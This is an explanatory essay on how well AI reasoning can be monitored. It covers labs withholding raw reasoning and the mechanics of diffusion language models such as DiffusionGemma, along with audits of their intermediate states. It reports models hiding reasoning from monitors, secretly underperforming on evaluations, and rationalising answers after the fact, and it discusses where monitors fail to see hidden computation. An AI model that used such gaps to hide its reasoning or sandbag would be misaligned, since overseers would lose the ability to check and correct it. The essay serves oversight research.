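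Anthropic at first showed raw reasoning instead of summaries. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), which announced this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, said it would help users check answers and help researchers spot deception. The post also warned that attackers might use the text to plan ways around the model's safeguards, and that a model might start to conceal its thoughts if it learned they were visible. Anthropic now gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for showing summaries.

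Developers who build on these models have objected. Willison was "not at all happy" with OpenAI's decision. McCanna inspected the session logs of Anthropic's coding agent, found a 600-character encrypted signature in place of the reasoning, and advised others to know this before promising anyone an audit trail. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes customers' ability to monitor OpenAI's reasoning models as structurally limited.

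Asking the model to reason in its visible answer is a poor way around the restriction. Anthropic's newer models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer, and models that know about a monitor hide more there than in their thinking text. In *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output*, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate at secretly underperforming was 47% when it reasoned in the answer and 8% when it reasoned in its thinking text.

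The companies have mostly good reasons to keep raw reasoning from the public and competitors, but those reasons don't justify deleting it or withholding it from every outside auditor. Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified third parties access, which would leave most of the secrecy intact. METR's study shows that such access is practical, since OpenAI gave METR the reasoning traces of some of its models.

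## Diffusion models: text refined all at once

A diffusion language model generates text by repeatedly overwriting it, whereas systems that edit or summarise their drafts overwrite only occasionally. The model predicts every token of a block at once, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats the process until the block stops changing. The finished block looks like any other text, so a reader can't tell which words came first.

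Developers build these models mainly for speed. An ordinary model must load its weights from memory for every new token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. A diffusion model produces many tokens per load. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma writes about 1,500 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it derives from, reaches about 300 even with a technique that speeds it up.

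### Filling in blanks

The simplest version is *masked diffusion*. During training, developers take a finished text, choose a ratio $t$ between 0 and 1, and blank out each token $y^i$ with probability $t$:

$$y^i_t = \begin{cases} \text{blank} & \text{with probability } t, \\ y^i & \text{with probability } 1-t. \end{cases}$$

The network learns to predict the missing tokens from the remaining tokens on either side. When $t$ is 1, no tokens remain, so the network also learns how to begin generating text.

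Generation starts from a block of blanks. At each step the model computes a probability distribution $p_i$ for every blank position $i$, and the probability of its best guess serves as its confidence, $c_i = \max_v p_i(v)$. The program then fills in the $q$ positions with the highest confidence,

$$B = \text{TopK}_{i \in M}(c_i,\, q),$$

where $M$ is the set of positions still blank. It runs the model again on the partly filled block and repeats this until no blanks are left.

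Suppose the block for the pens problem has reached "4 × 6 = __. __ + 3 = __. The answer is __." The model assigns a probability of 97% to "24" in the first blank, 95% to "24" in the second, and 60% and 70% to "27" in the last two. With $q = 2$, the program fills in the two 24s. On the next pass, the model's input includes "24 + 3 =", and its probabilities for "27" rise. If the probability of the final "27" had been 99% from the start, the program would have written the answer first, but the finished text would be identical.

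A weakness of the method is that it chooses each token in a step without regard to the others filled in at the same time. *SetCommit* (2026) points out that the usual rule judges each position in isolation, so it may fill several neighbouring blanks whose right values depend on one another. The basic method can't correct the resulting errors because, as Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* notes, a filled blank stays filled. Some newer methods, including *SetCommit*, can turn a filled token back into a blank.

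### How DiffusionGemma refines a canvas

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. It has no blanks. Its canvas of 256 positions starts out full of random tokens from the vocabulary, and any token can replace any other for as long as the model is working on that canvas. Each step has four parts:

1. The model makes one forward pass over the canvas. Every position can attend to the prompt and to all the other positions, including those to its right. The pass gives a score $\ell_i(v)$ for each vocabulary token $v$ at each position $i$.
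2. The program turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = \text{softmax}(\ell_i/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 0.8 towards 0.4 over the steps, which favours the leading guesses more and more.
3. It averages the vocabulary's token vectors, weighted by these probabilities, into a *soft embedding* for each position: $s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\,W_e[:,v]$.
4. It draws a candidate token for each position from $p_i$, keeps the candidates at the positions where the model is most certain, and puts fresh random tokens everywhere else.

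The next pass receives the new canvas and the soft embeddings. If the model is torn between "8" and "9" at some position, the canvas may show a random word there, but the soft embedding still carries a blend of the two digits. (How much people can read in what passes between steps is a separate question, and the model's opaque serial depth depends on the answer.)

To decide which positions to keep, the program measures uncertainty by entropy, $H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\ln p_i(v)$. A position split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and one with a 99% favourite and a single rival has about 0.06. The program sorts the positions from lowest entropy to highest and keeps the largest number $k$ for which

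$$H_{(1)} + H_{(2)} + \dots + H_{(k-1)} \le 0.1.$$

With six positions at 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.69, it would keep the first five, because the four lowest add up to 0.09. Keeping the sixth would add the fifth's 0.20 to that sum, bringing it to 0.29.

The limit exists because the model draws all the candidates independently, and independent guesses clash less when each is nearly certain. They still clash sometimes. In one of the technical report's examples, the model was extracting a person's hobbies from a paragraph, and its first canvas contained "bakingaking sourdough", which the next step corrected to "baking sourdough bread".

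A token the model keeps is held only for the next pass and can change after that. According to *One Block Ahead* (2026), no position is fixed until the whole block is finished. The program stops when the average entropy is below 0.005 and the top prediction at every position matches the one from the previous step, or when it reaches 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average, then outputs the top predictions.

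So the "production" of a token could mean the step at which the program first kept it, the step at which the model's top prediction for that position stopped changing, or the end of the block. The second is the most useful to an auditor. Call it the *settling time*:

$$s_i = \min\{\,t : \text{the top prediction at } i \text{ is the same at every step from } t \text{ on}\,\}.$$

Anyone who saves the top predictions at every step can calculate it afterwards, but the finished text doesn't contain it.

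### Why the blocks still come in order

A canvas has a fixed length of 256 tokens, and most reasoning is longer. DiffusionGemma therefore finishes one canvas, permanently freezes its tokens, adds them to the prompt and starts another. The model stores the attention keys and values for the finished text, computed with the ordinary causal mask, so that later canvases can reuse them. If new text could change old text, the model would have to recompute these keys and values repeatedly as the answer grew.

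This arrangement saves more of the order than one might expect. In thinking mode, the model's outputs averaged about 4,000 tokens on seven benchmarks, or roughly 16 canvases. For 4,096 tokens written one at a time, there are 8,386,560 ways for one token to influence another. With 16 canvases, all influences within a canvas become possible in both directions, and the count is

$$16 \times 256 \times 255 + \binom{16}{2} \times 256^2 = 8{,}908{,}800,$$

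an increase of only 6%. An answer that fits in one canvas is another matter. The number of possible influences doubles, and the order on the page excludes none of them.

Developers can also run DiffusionGemma's weights from left to right, which gives a transcript in the order the text was produced. The model is then about seven times slower, which removes the reason for choosing it over other models. It scores better this way, however, with 84.2% against 69.1% on the AIME 2026 mathematics test.

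### Asking for the answer first

The ability to write out of order matters most when the answer has to appear before the reasoning. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave three models of similar size the same mathematics problems twice, asking once for the reasoning first and once for the answer first. When the answer comes first, an autoregressive model has to settle on it before writing any reasoning, while a diffusion model can leave the answer open while it writes the reasoning.

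Qwen2.5-7B, the autoregressive model, lost up to 67% of its accuracy in relative terms when the answer came first. LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model trained from scratch, lost at most 14% according to the paper's headline figure, though one of the paper's detailed comparisons gives 17%. Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from an autoregressive one, lost about 46% on school-level word problems, so training evidently matters as well as design.

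Yu and colleagues built a test in which they hid a few numbers in a long passage and asked for the result of a formula. LLaDA filled in one token per step for 256 steps, so the step at which it completed its answer shows how much other text was there at the time. The researchers compared the usual rule, which fills in the most confident guess first, with one that forced the same model to write from left to right.

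| Formula | Step at which the answer was complete, most confident first | The same, forced left to right |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 |

For simple addition, the answer was complete when the block held only about ten tokens, so the reasoning that later appeared below it can't have produced it. For the third formula, the answer wasn't complete until about sixty tokens were in place, so the reasoning may have helped. The answer also came late for the last formula, but LLaDA got only one of 109 such problems right.

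Writing order explains only part of LLaDA's resilience. With the answer placed first, LLaDA scored 57.3% under the usual rule and 47.2% when forced to write from left to right, so the freedom to write the reasoning before the answer added about ten percentage points. Qwen scored 29.4%. Even when LLaDA had to answer before writing any reasoning, it could apparently work out many of the answers in its hidden vectors.

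### What DiffusionGemma settles first

Engels and colleagues followed DiffusionGemma's top predictions from step to step and found several things that no autoregressive model could do. One is to fix the length of a response before its content. They asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences. After a single step the model was almost certain that every position beyond the 55th would hold padding, the filler that follows the end of a text, although it was still unsure of many of the words. The final response had 50 tokens. If $p_i$ is the probability of padding at position $i$, the expected length is

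$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_i (1 - p_i),$$

and this sum tracked the eventual length closely after one step and almost perfectly two steps later, whatever number of sentences they requested.

The overall structure of code tends to appear before the details. When asked for a function that finds a particular stretch of a list, the model first wrote the function's name and the markers around the code block, then the main loop, and only then the variables and comments above the loop. A reviewer reading from the top would assume the model started from those variables and comments, when it had added them to fit the existing loop.

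In the clearest case, Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to state its answer before explaining. At step 3 its predictions were split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, with 12 as the leading two-digit candidate. At step 4 its leading answer was 9. Over the next three steps it filled in the reasoning below the answer, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and the answer changed to 8 with much higher confidence. The correct answer is 8, since the squares run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784; counting 400 as well would give 9. The finished text opens with 8, which makes it look as if the model had the answer before it filled in the reasoning.

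The technical report has a similar example that allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of model. Both had to calculate $7 \times (\sqrt{111+10} - 3) - 9^2$, again giving the answer first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, reached −25 and added a correction at the end. DiffusionGemma also guessed −1 at first, but changed it to −15 and then to −25, and finished the whole text in five steps. A user would prefer DiffusionGemma's response, but an investigator would learn more from Gemma 4's because it still contains the wrong guess.

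These revisions don't always happen. Engels and colleagues also saw the model lock in an answer before the reasoning had taken shape, often where a different answer would have shifted every later token by one position. They list how often all these behaviours occur as an open question, and in the two arithmetic examples the prompt asked for the unusual order. The cases show that DiffusionGemma can reason from the bottom of the page upwards, but not that it usually does.

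### The pull back to left to right

There is good evidence that diffusion models mostly write in something close to reading order. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, counted how often a model's next token went into the leftmost blank that remained. With $p_c$ for the position filled at step $c$ and $M_{c-1}$ for the blanks just before it, their score is

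$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{c=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p_c = \min M_{c-1}\,\big],$$

which is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and close to 0 for a random order. The models were free to fill in whatever they were most confident of.

| Model | Usual decoding | With a method for faster decoding | After further training on long chains of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Dream-7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

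The researchers made LLaDA generate text block by block, which may raise its score somewhat. Even so, its most confident guess was usually the next word. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since people write arguments in order and each step of a worked solution is much easier to predict from the steps before it. Filling in positions at random brought the score close to zero, but accuracy on mathematics collapsed.

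This fits the answer-first experiments better than it may seem. When the reasoning stands above the answer, a model that writes its reasoning first is also writing from left to right, so a high score could reflect either habit. Yu and colleagues' prompts separate the two. Dream follows reading order more closely than LLaDA, and its performance also dropped more when the answer had to come first.

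DiffusionGemma also descends from an autoregressive model, and how closely it follows reading order depends on the kind of text. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when it first kept a token at each position in 600 responses. They compared that order with the order on the page using Kendall's $\tau_b$, a correlation that is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for prose, code, mathematics and factual questions, but −0.04 for JSON, a rigid data format in which the task largely dictates the layout.

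The order looks closer to reading order when tokens are grouped into longer stretches. For mathematics, the correlation was 0.59 when Asaria and colleagues grouped the tokens in fours and 0.91 when they grouped them in stretches of 64. Many neighboring tokens have no order to measure, because the program kept about 25 tokens of a mathematics answer at a time. It also dropped tokens it had already kept. This happened 4,524 times across the 600 responses, and only 220 responses had no such reversal. Asaria and colleagues left padding out of the analysis. The program decides the length of an answer early by placing padding first, at the far end of the canvas, so including it would have turned the correlation to about −0.9.

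The task also seems to affect the order. In the technical report, DiffusionGemma had to write twenty binary digits, each determined by the two before it, and it resolved them roughly from left to right in seven steps. When the model instead applied the same rule to a string in the prompt, no output digit depended on another, and it resolved all the digits together in four steps. The order in which the model resolves a canvas can therefore give some evidence of which parts depended on which, unlike the order of an autoregressive transcript, which is the same whatever the dependencies.

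### Answers that settle before their reasoning

An autoregressive model asked to reason first will always write its answer last, including when it knew the answer from the start. In a diffusion model, post-hoc rationalisation can leave a trace. Here are two invented runs on the pens problem, both of which end in the same text:

| Step | Run A: working | Run A: answer | Run B: working | Run B: answer |
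|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsettled | 27 | Unsettled | 30 |
| 3 | Unsettled | 27 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 30 |
| 5 | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 + 3 = 27 | 27 | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 + 3 = 27 | 27 |

In run A the model had its answer on the first pass, when the canvas held only random tokens and there were no soft embeddings from earlier steps. The 27 must therefore have come from the prompt and the computation inside that one pass. The model added the working later. In run B the answer changed once the working was complete, as one would expect if the model used it. An auditor with only the finished text cannot tell these runs apart without rerunning the model.

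In a follow-up study of DiffusionGemma, researchers checked whether real answers behave like this. They used trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and chains of several calculations. For each problem, they recorded the step after which the answer stopped changing. Separately, they replaced part of the reasoning with random tokens, kept those tokens fixed through every step, and measured how often this changed the answer.

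Answers that survived the damage to their reasoning had typically settled before the reasoning did, while answers that depended on the reasoning stayed uncertain until it was in place. Problems that other AI models rated as harder tended to fall into the second group. This matches the pattern in LLaDA, where sums settled almost at once and multiplications settled later, and it agrees with the argument from need. However, the study was small and compared answers with reasoning in only one run per problem.

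### From timing to cause

Settling times can be collected without extra runs, and an auditor could use them to choose which of a thousand explanations to examine first. They don't establish what caused an answer, and they can make an explanation look more or less faithful than it is.

An early answer may still depend on the reasoning that follows it. In run A the model got 27 without the working, but if the working had come to 28, the model might have changed its answer, as it did with the squares. If so, the working acted as a check, even though nothing visibly changed. Timing can show that the answer did not come from the reasoning, but not that the reasoning had no effect.

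A late answer is even weaker evidence, because a hard problem may delay both the answer and the reasoning without either helping the other. The answer may also be late for a trivial reason, perhaps because the model hasn't set how many digits to leave room for. Timing also depends on the rule for filling in tokens. With the same weights and problems, LLaDA completed its answers to the hardest formula at step 203 under one rule and at step 13 under the other. An auditor who compares settling times across systems, or across two versions of one system's software, could easily mistake a change in the rule for a change in how the model reasons.

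Asaria and colleagues make the same point about their own correlations, which are consistent with a left-to-right writing habit but don't prove that the model reasons in that order. Many tokens will also settle at the same step, because each canvas takes about 12 steps and a dozen or more tokens are kept at each. Two lines that settle together might have influenced each other in earlier steps, or not at all.

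Establishing cause requires interfering with the run, as the follow-up study did by scrambling the reasoning. Researchers could also run the opposite test, which would be just as informative, by holding the answer to the pens problem at 26 from the first step and watching the working. If the model still writes 24 + 3 = 27, it isn't changing the working to fit the answer. If it writes a sum that comes to 26, it is rationalising the answer. An autoregressive model allows a version of this test only if the answer comes before the working.

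All of this works only within one canvas. If the reasoning fills fifteen canvases and the answer is in the sixteenth, the answer will settle last regardless of what produced it, just as in an ordinary transcript. Settling times are therefore most useful for short explanations and much less useful for the long deliberation that worries overseers most. Much larger canvases would make settling times more useful for long deliberation, but they would also increase the share of the reasoning that has no fixed order.

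## What a diffusion model's intermediate states reveal

Settling times capture very little of what a diffusion run produces. Anyone who runs DiffusionGemma can also save the canvases and soft embeddings that pass from one step to the next. In June 2026, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an audit of these states. They distinguish *variable transparency*, which is whether people can understand snapshots of the computation, from *algorithmic transparency*, which is whether people can use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

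A person who can read every snapshot may still be unable to tell how the model reached its answer. In the invented run of the pens problem where the answer changed from 30 to 27, the snapshots don't show whether the working led the model to correct the answer or the model would have improved its guess anyway.

### One model, two depths

Engels and colleagues calculated DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth twice, once assuming that the states between steps are readable and once assuming that they aren't. They treated the finished text as readable in both calculations. All the figures are upper bounds for a context of about 256,000 tokens.

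| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, the autoregressive parent | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 steps, and most canvases take far fewer. If every step adds the same amount, the two figures for DiffusionGemma imply a depth of

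$$11{,}136 + 12{,}435\,T$$

for $T$ unreadable steps. At 12 to 16 steps, which is typical, this comes to between 7.6 and 9.9 times Gemma 4's depth. That is much less alarming than 28.6, but a hard problem can still use all 48 steps.

The baseline is also somewhat inflated. Gemma 4 26B scores well above the larger Gemma 4 31B, at 13,750, partly because the software counts a routine that sorts tokens before sending them to different parts of the network and then restores their order, which adds no reasoning. The ratios are therefore rough, but DiffusionGemma still has about the same depth as its parent if people can read the soft embeddings, and many times more if they can't.

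### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

A soft embedding gives more weight to the vectors of likely tokens, which is a reason to expect that people can read it. But the vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, and small differences in the weights of thousands of unlikely ones could carry information that no reader would notice.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the model needs that information by removing it. One version of the test kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position. The other kept every token with a probability above 0.03. In both versions the kept tokens retained their exact probabilities, and the software spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary:

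$$p'_i(v) = \begin{cases} p_i(v) & \text{if } v \in K_i, \\[4pt] \dfrac{1 - \sum_{u \in K_i} p_i(u)}{V - |K_i|} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $K_i$ is the set of tokens kept at position $i$ and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 60%, "9" 33% and "7" 2%, and the remaining 5% is scattered. The 0.03 cut keeps "8" and "9". It then shares the other 7% among all the remaining tokens, so "7" ends up no more likely than any random word.

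The researchers applied the cuts at every position and every step while the model worked on coding problems, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. With either cut, the model scored as well as it did without one. Keeping fewer tokens lowered the scores. At most 33 tokens can have a probability above 0.03 at any position, and only one does where the model is confident. A short list of tokens therefore seems to hold most of the information the next step uses.

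The test may exaggerate how much the model depends on unlikely tokens, because the model never saw leftover probability spread so evenly in training, and the unfamiliar input could itself do harm. But the test is lenient in other ways. An average score can stay level while a few problems fail, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the cut does real damage on some problems. The cut also preserves the exact probabilities of the kept tokens, and a model could in principle use them to carry information.

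### What the likely tokens are

A short list of tokens is only readable if the tokens make sense to a reader. To check this, Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. They let it write up to four canvases per prompt and run all 48 steps on each. They then put every kept token into the first of these categories that fitted:

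1. It is the final token at its position.
2. It is a final token at most ten positions away.
3. It is similar in meaning to the final token at its position.
4. It is similar in meaning to a final token at most ten positions away.
5. It is none of these, and counts as uninterpretable.

A token counted as "similar" if its vector was among the 50 nearest neighbours of the final token's vector. With the 0.03 cutoff, more than 85% of the tokens fell into the first four categories even at the earliest steps. The states were mostly guesses at the final text in the same position or nearby.

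The top-eight cut did worse, particularly at late steps. By then the model usually gives one token most of the probability, and the other seven are close to noise. Engels and colleagues still count this as a concern, because they can't rule out that the apparent noise carries reasoning. The 1.1 figure is therefore based on the 0.03 cut, which preserved the model's performance and left mostly recognisable tokens.

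The categories are broad, but they still exclude most tokens. Twenty-one positions with 51 acceptable tokens each allow at most 1,071 different tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. A rare word would seldom match by chance, although "the" or a comma often would.

The tokens that matched nothing may be more interesting to an overseer than the ones that matched. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, a post by the same team summarising the audit, suggests that some of them are guesses at a different version of the sentence, or intermediate results that the model is using. Something the model worked out but omitted from its answer might well show up as a confident token that resembles nothing in the final text.

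Engels and colleagues say that their argument "is not airtight". People can misread ordinary reasoning too, but they are more likely to mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless when the words come from a vector. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites the audit less carefully, as evidence that the vectors map to readable tokens, "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency". But the cuts and the token categories are evidence about snapshots, and the audit team still considers DiffusionGemma "less algorithmically transparent" than comparable autoregressive models.

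### How well monitors do with the finished text

Engels and colleagues also ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through the open-source part of OpenAI's monitorability evaluations. The monitors read the finished chain of thought and the output, but not the intermediate states, and did about equally well on both models.

Six of the 12 open-source datasets gave a usable comparison: three sets of science and mathematics questions with hints, one test of sycophancy, and two tests of whether the reasoning shows which theorem or physical law the solution used. On five of the other datasets, at least one of the models reacted too weakly to the change that the monitor was supposed to detect. The last dataset tests whether a model lies about having analysed a chart that the researchers had removed, and DiffusionGemma never lied about this. The result is encouraging for the properties that the six usable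 datasets test, but it doesn't cover others, such as deliberate underperformance, because the dataset for that gave no usable comparison.

DiffusionGemma also wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on every evaluation, partly because a late stage of reinforcement learning nearly halved the length of its outputs. On the capability benchmarks where DiffusionGemma averaged about 4,000 tokens, Gemma 4 averaged 7,207, according to the technical report. OpenAI found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning should have made it harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma might be easier to monitor than Gemma 4 at equal lengths, but Engels and colleagues couldn't check because developers can't set the length of either model's reasoning.

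The number of canvases is a more serious confounder, because it probably made DiffusionGemma look easier to monitor. Its runs on these evaluations spanned many canvases, and between canvases it works in reading order like any other model. A monitor could do well on such runs and much worse on reasoning that fits in a single canvas, where later text can shape earlier text. The audit did not measure that case.

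### Tokens and sentences without a fixed place

Some intermediate states do not form a coherent draft. DiffusionGemma sometimes predicts that a word will appear before determining where, and spreads the word's probability over several neighbouring positions. Engels and colleagues call this *token smearing*. When they asked for a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, the word "bracket" was a likely token across a large part of the function's description before it settled into its final positions. Line breaks and commas often smear too.

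Smearing is less common when each token depends on the one before. In one test, the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, where each even number is followed by its half and each odd number by three times itself plus one. The model couldn't predict more than one number ahead, so it had nothing to smear.

In *sequence smearing*, two versions of a whole passage overlap. This happened in the question about square numbers, when the answer could still have one digit or two. A second digit would shift everything after it one position to the right, so at step 3 the positions after the answer held a roughly equal mixture of the same sentence in two alignments. One step later, the shifted version had almost disappeared.

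Mixtures like this are hard to read because the probabilities are separate for each position and don't record which tokens belong together. Suppose two versions of a ten-token passage are equally likely and differ at every position. The log then shows two candidates in each of ten places, which a reader could combine in

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

ways. Only two of these are the versions the model was considering. Grammar would help a person find them when the versions are ordinary sentences, but it would help less with code or numbers.

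Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, a standard method in which software keeps several candidate texts and extends the most promising. They find it somewhat concerning that a model might do the same inside its canvas. But the competing versions they saw differed only in spacing. They also looked for a model holding two passages with quite different meanings, and found no convincing case.

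### The 3 that became "Gold"

The audit's best example of a missing step is a number sequence. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence similar to the Fibonacci numbers, in which earlier terms determine the next one, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units place. Applied to the Fibonacci numbers themselves, the rule would give

> 1, 2, Gold, 5, 8, 1Gold, 21.

Getting from 2 to 5 requires adding 3, but the 3 must not appear in the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger autoregressive model, can't do the task without writing out its reasoning first.

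Within the canvas, DiffusionGemma often wrote the digit 3 first, filled in the later terms, and changed the 3 to "Gold" once those terms had settled. The finished text contains the right sequence and no trace of the number that the model apparently used to calculate it. Sometimes the replacement failed. "Gold" rose to second or third place among the predictions but never overtook the 3, perhaps because a prediction that was very confident early on is hard for the model to undo.

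Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms. They infer this from the order in which the predictions changed, which makes it likely but does not prove it. A direct test would keep the 3 off the canvas from the start and check whether the later terms go wrong.

This omission is harmless, because the prompt asks for it and any reader can work out what "Gold" stands for. It matters for oversight, though, that a model can put a readable intermediate result on the canvas, use it, and then overwrite it. The token categories might not reveal such a case either, because a 3 surrounded by other digits would probably count as similar to a nearby final token, and so as an ordinary guess.

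The intermediate canvases do contain the 3, however. An autoregressive model that produced the same line without reasoning first would have to work out the hidden number in its internal vectors, and no token would show it. An overseer may therefore learn more from DiffusionGemma than from an autoregressive model that answers directly, but only with a log of every step, because the final text is the same in both cases.

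### When the less likely tokens matter

Engels and colleagues found that scores fell when they kept only the top few tokens, which suggested that the model needed the others. The follow-up study that compared how answers and reasoning settle re-examined this experiment and found that the restricted model often got stuck repeating one token and never reached an answer.

They gave the model up to 96 steps instead of 48, raised the temperature, and lowered the limit that controls how many tokens it keeps at each step from 0.1 to 0.02. With these settings, the model performed well even when they kept only the most likely token at each position. The earlier losses therefore seem to have come largely from the sampling procedure. The technical report makes this more plausible because it describes similar repetition in an earlier version of the model when limited to 48 steps, and lists occasional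 stuttering as a known problem of the final version.

This is further evidence that the states are readable, but it applies to a slower procedure than the one Google DeepMind recommends. A model that works without the less likely tokens when given many steps may still use them when given few.

The same researchers then looked for tasks in which the model does calculate with less likely tokens. In one, it had to pick a letter between A and W and then write the letter three places later. Without intervention, it wrote G and J. At an intermediate step, the researchers raised the probability of H as the first letter but kept it below that of G. One step later, the model's top choice for the second letter had changed from J to K, three places after H. The top choice for the first letter was still G, so someone following only the top tokens would have seen the second letter change for no visible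 reason.

The effect also appeared when the researchers added several letters at once. The matching second letters all gained probability more often than expected by chance, as if the model had shifted several candidates in parallel. But shifting letters by a fixed amount is an easy operation to apply to a blend of vectors, and the researchers found no significant effect when they tried multiplication and absolute values instead.

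In the letter task, the researchers had put the extra candidates there themselves. They found one case in which the model produced a second candidate on its own, when they asked for a palindrome made of whole words. For the first few steps the canvas read "All leaves fall when leaves fall all," while the probability of "All for one and one for all" grew from almost nothing until that phrase replaced it. When the researchers removed the second phrase's probability while it was still the less likely of the two, the first phrase stayed.

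In the palindrome example, two phrases with different meanings competed in one canvas, which is close to what Engels and colleagues had looked for without success. The example also shows why a log of top tokens could be incomplete, since it would record the switch but not what led up to it. But both phrases were made of ordinary words and were easy to recognise in the probabilities. The follow-up found no case in which the model used the vectors for a complicated calculation that people couldn't read.

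### Signals inside the unfinished text

An experiment on other diffusion models provides stronger causal evidence that the unfinished canvas matters. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) gave LLaDA, Dream and iLLaDA multiple-choice questions that require combining several facts. At step 20 of 32, they inserted the relevant evidence into a reserved part of the canvas. At step 24, they blanked out either the answer alone or both the answer and the reasoning, then let the model refill the blanks.

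| What the researchers blanked | Evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct | 41.3% |
| The answer | Correct | 55.6% |
| The answer and the reasoning | Correct | 96.7% |
| The answer and the reasoning | None | 33.6% |

Blanking the answer helped only a little because the model mostly rebuilt it from the old reasoning, even with better evidence on the canvas. The last row shows that rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain, because when the evidence was false and the researchers blanked both parts, the models gave the planted wrong answer 90.0% of the time.

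Liao and Li also moved half-finished reasoning from one run into another that had the opposite evidence. This shifted the second run's answer towards the first run's answer by 28.3 percentage points more than inserting the same tokens in scrambled order did. An investigator with a saved canvas could use the same method to test whether a piece of reasoning kept an answer from changing.

The results don't carry over to every model or task. When the models had to write short answers, the extra benefit of blanking the reasoning was 46 points for LLaDA and 63 for iLLaDA, but only 1 for Dream. In Liao and Li's procedure, a filled blank stays filled unless the researchers reopen it, whereas DiffusionGemma can revise any token until the canvas is finished. Old reasoning may therefore influence DiffusionGemma less.

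The hidden vectors inside each pass also contain useful signals. Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden vectors of LLaDA and Dream to predict whether an output would be correct. On reasoning tasks, the predictions improved over the denoising steps by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On most of the models tested in *D^2-Monitor* (2026), classifiers that used every step found safety-relevant information that classifiers using only the last step missed.

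DiffusionGemma's probabilities are a less consistent guide. Asaria and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence when it first kept its tokens predicted a correct answer. On the same scale, confidence scored 0.749 for school-level mathematics and 0.471 for factual recall, which is no better than guessing. A monitor that treated low confidence as a warning sign would therefore be of some use for mathematics questions but not for factual recall.

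Tools built for Gemma 4 largely work on DiffusionGemma too. The follow-up researchers trained classifiers for 56 concepts, such as whether a text is clickbait, on Gemma 4's hidden vectors and applied them to DiffusionGemma without retraining. The classifiers kept most of their accuracy. *Steering*, in which researchers add a direction to the hidden vectors to push the text towards, say, happiness, also kept most of its effect. The tools might not have transferred, since the two models' hidden vectors grow less alike from layer to layer. They probably did because DiffusionGemma was made by modifying Gemma 4. A diffusion model trained from scratch would have no autoregressive original whose tools could be reused.

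### What could overturn the result

The audit's reassuring findings depend on features of DiffusionGemma that developers could change, the simplest being the size of the canvas. The monitorability comparison relied on runs that spanned many canvases, but a single canvas of 4,096 tokens could hold the model's average answer. With a canvas that large, the snapshots might remain just as readable, but a reader could no longer rely on the order of finished blocks.

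The effect of reinforcement learning on readability is harder to predict. Engels and colleagues worry that heavy training on correct outcomes could make the states between steps more opaque. DiffusionGemma has already had one such stage of training, which rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer steps. That stage also made the model's predictions more certain, which should make them easier to read, because a confident prediction puts little probability on anything besides the leading token. But it raised the number of tokens per forward pass from 5 to nearly 20, so an auditor now gets about a quarter as many snapshots of the same amount of text. More training of this kind could make the steps between snapshots harder to follow, even if each snapshot is easy to read.

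Developers could also pass vectors between steps that are less closely tied to tokens. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a technique called loopholing, which passes the model's last hidden vector from step to step and skips DiffusionGemma's conversion to soft embeddings. An auditor could still calculate token probabilities from the hidden vector, but would have to show again that the model needs only the likely tokens.

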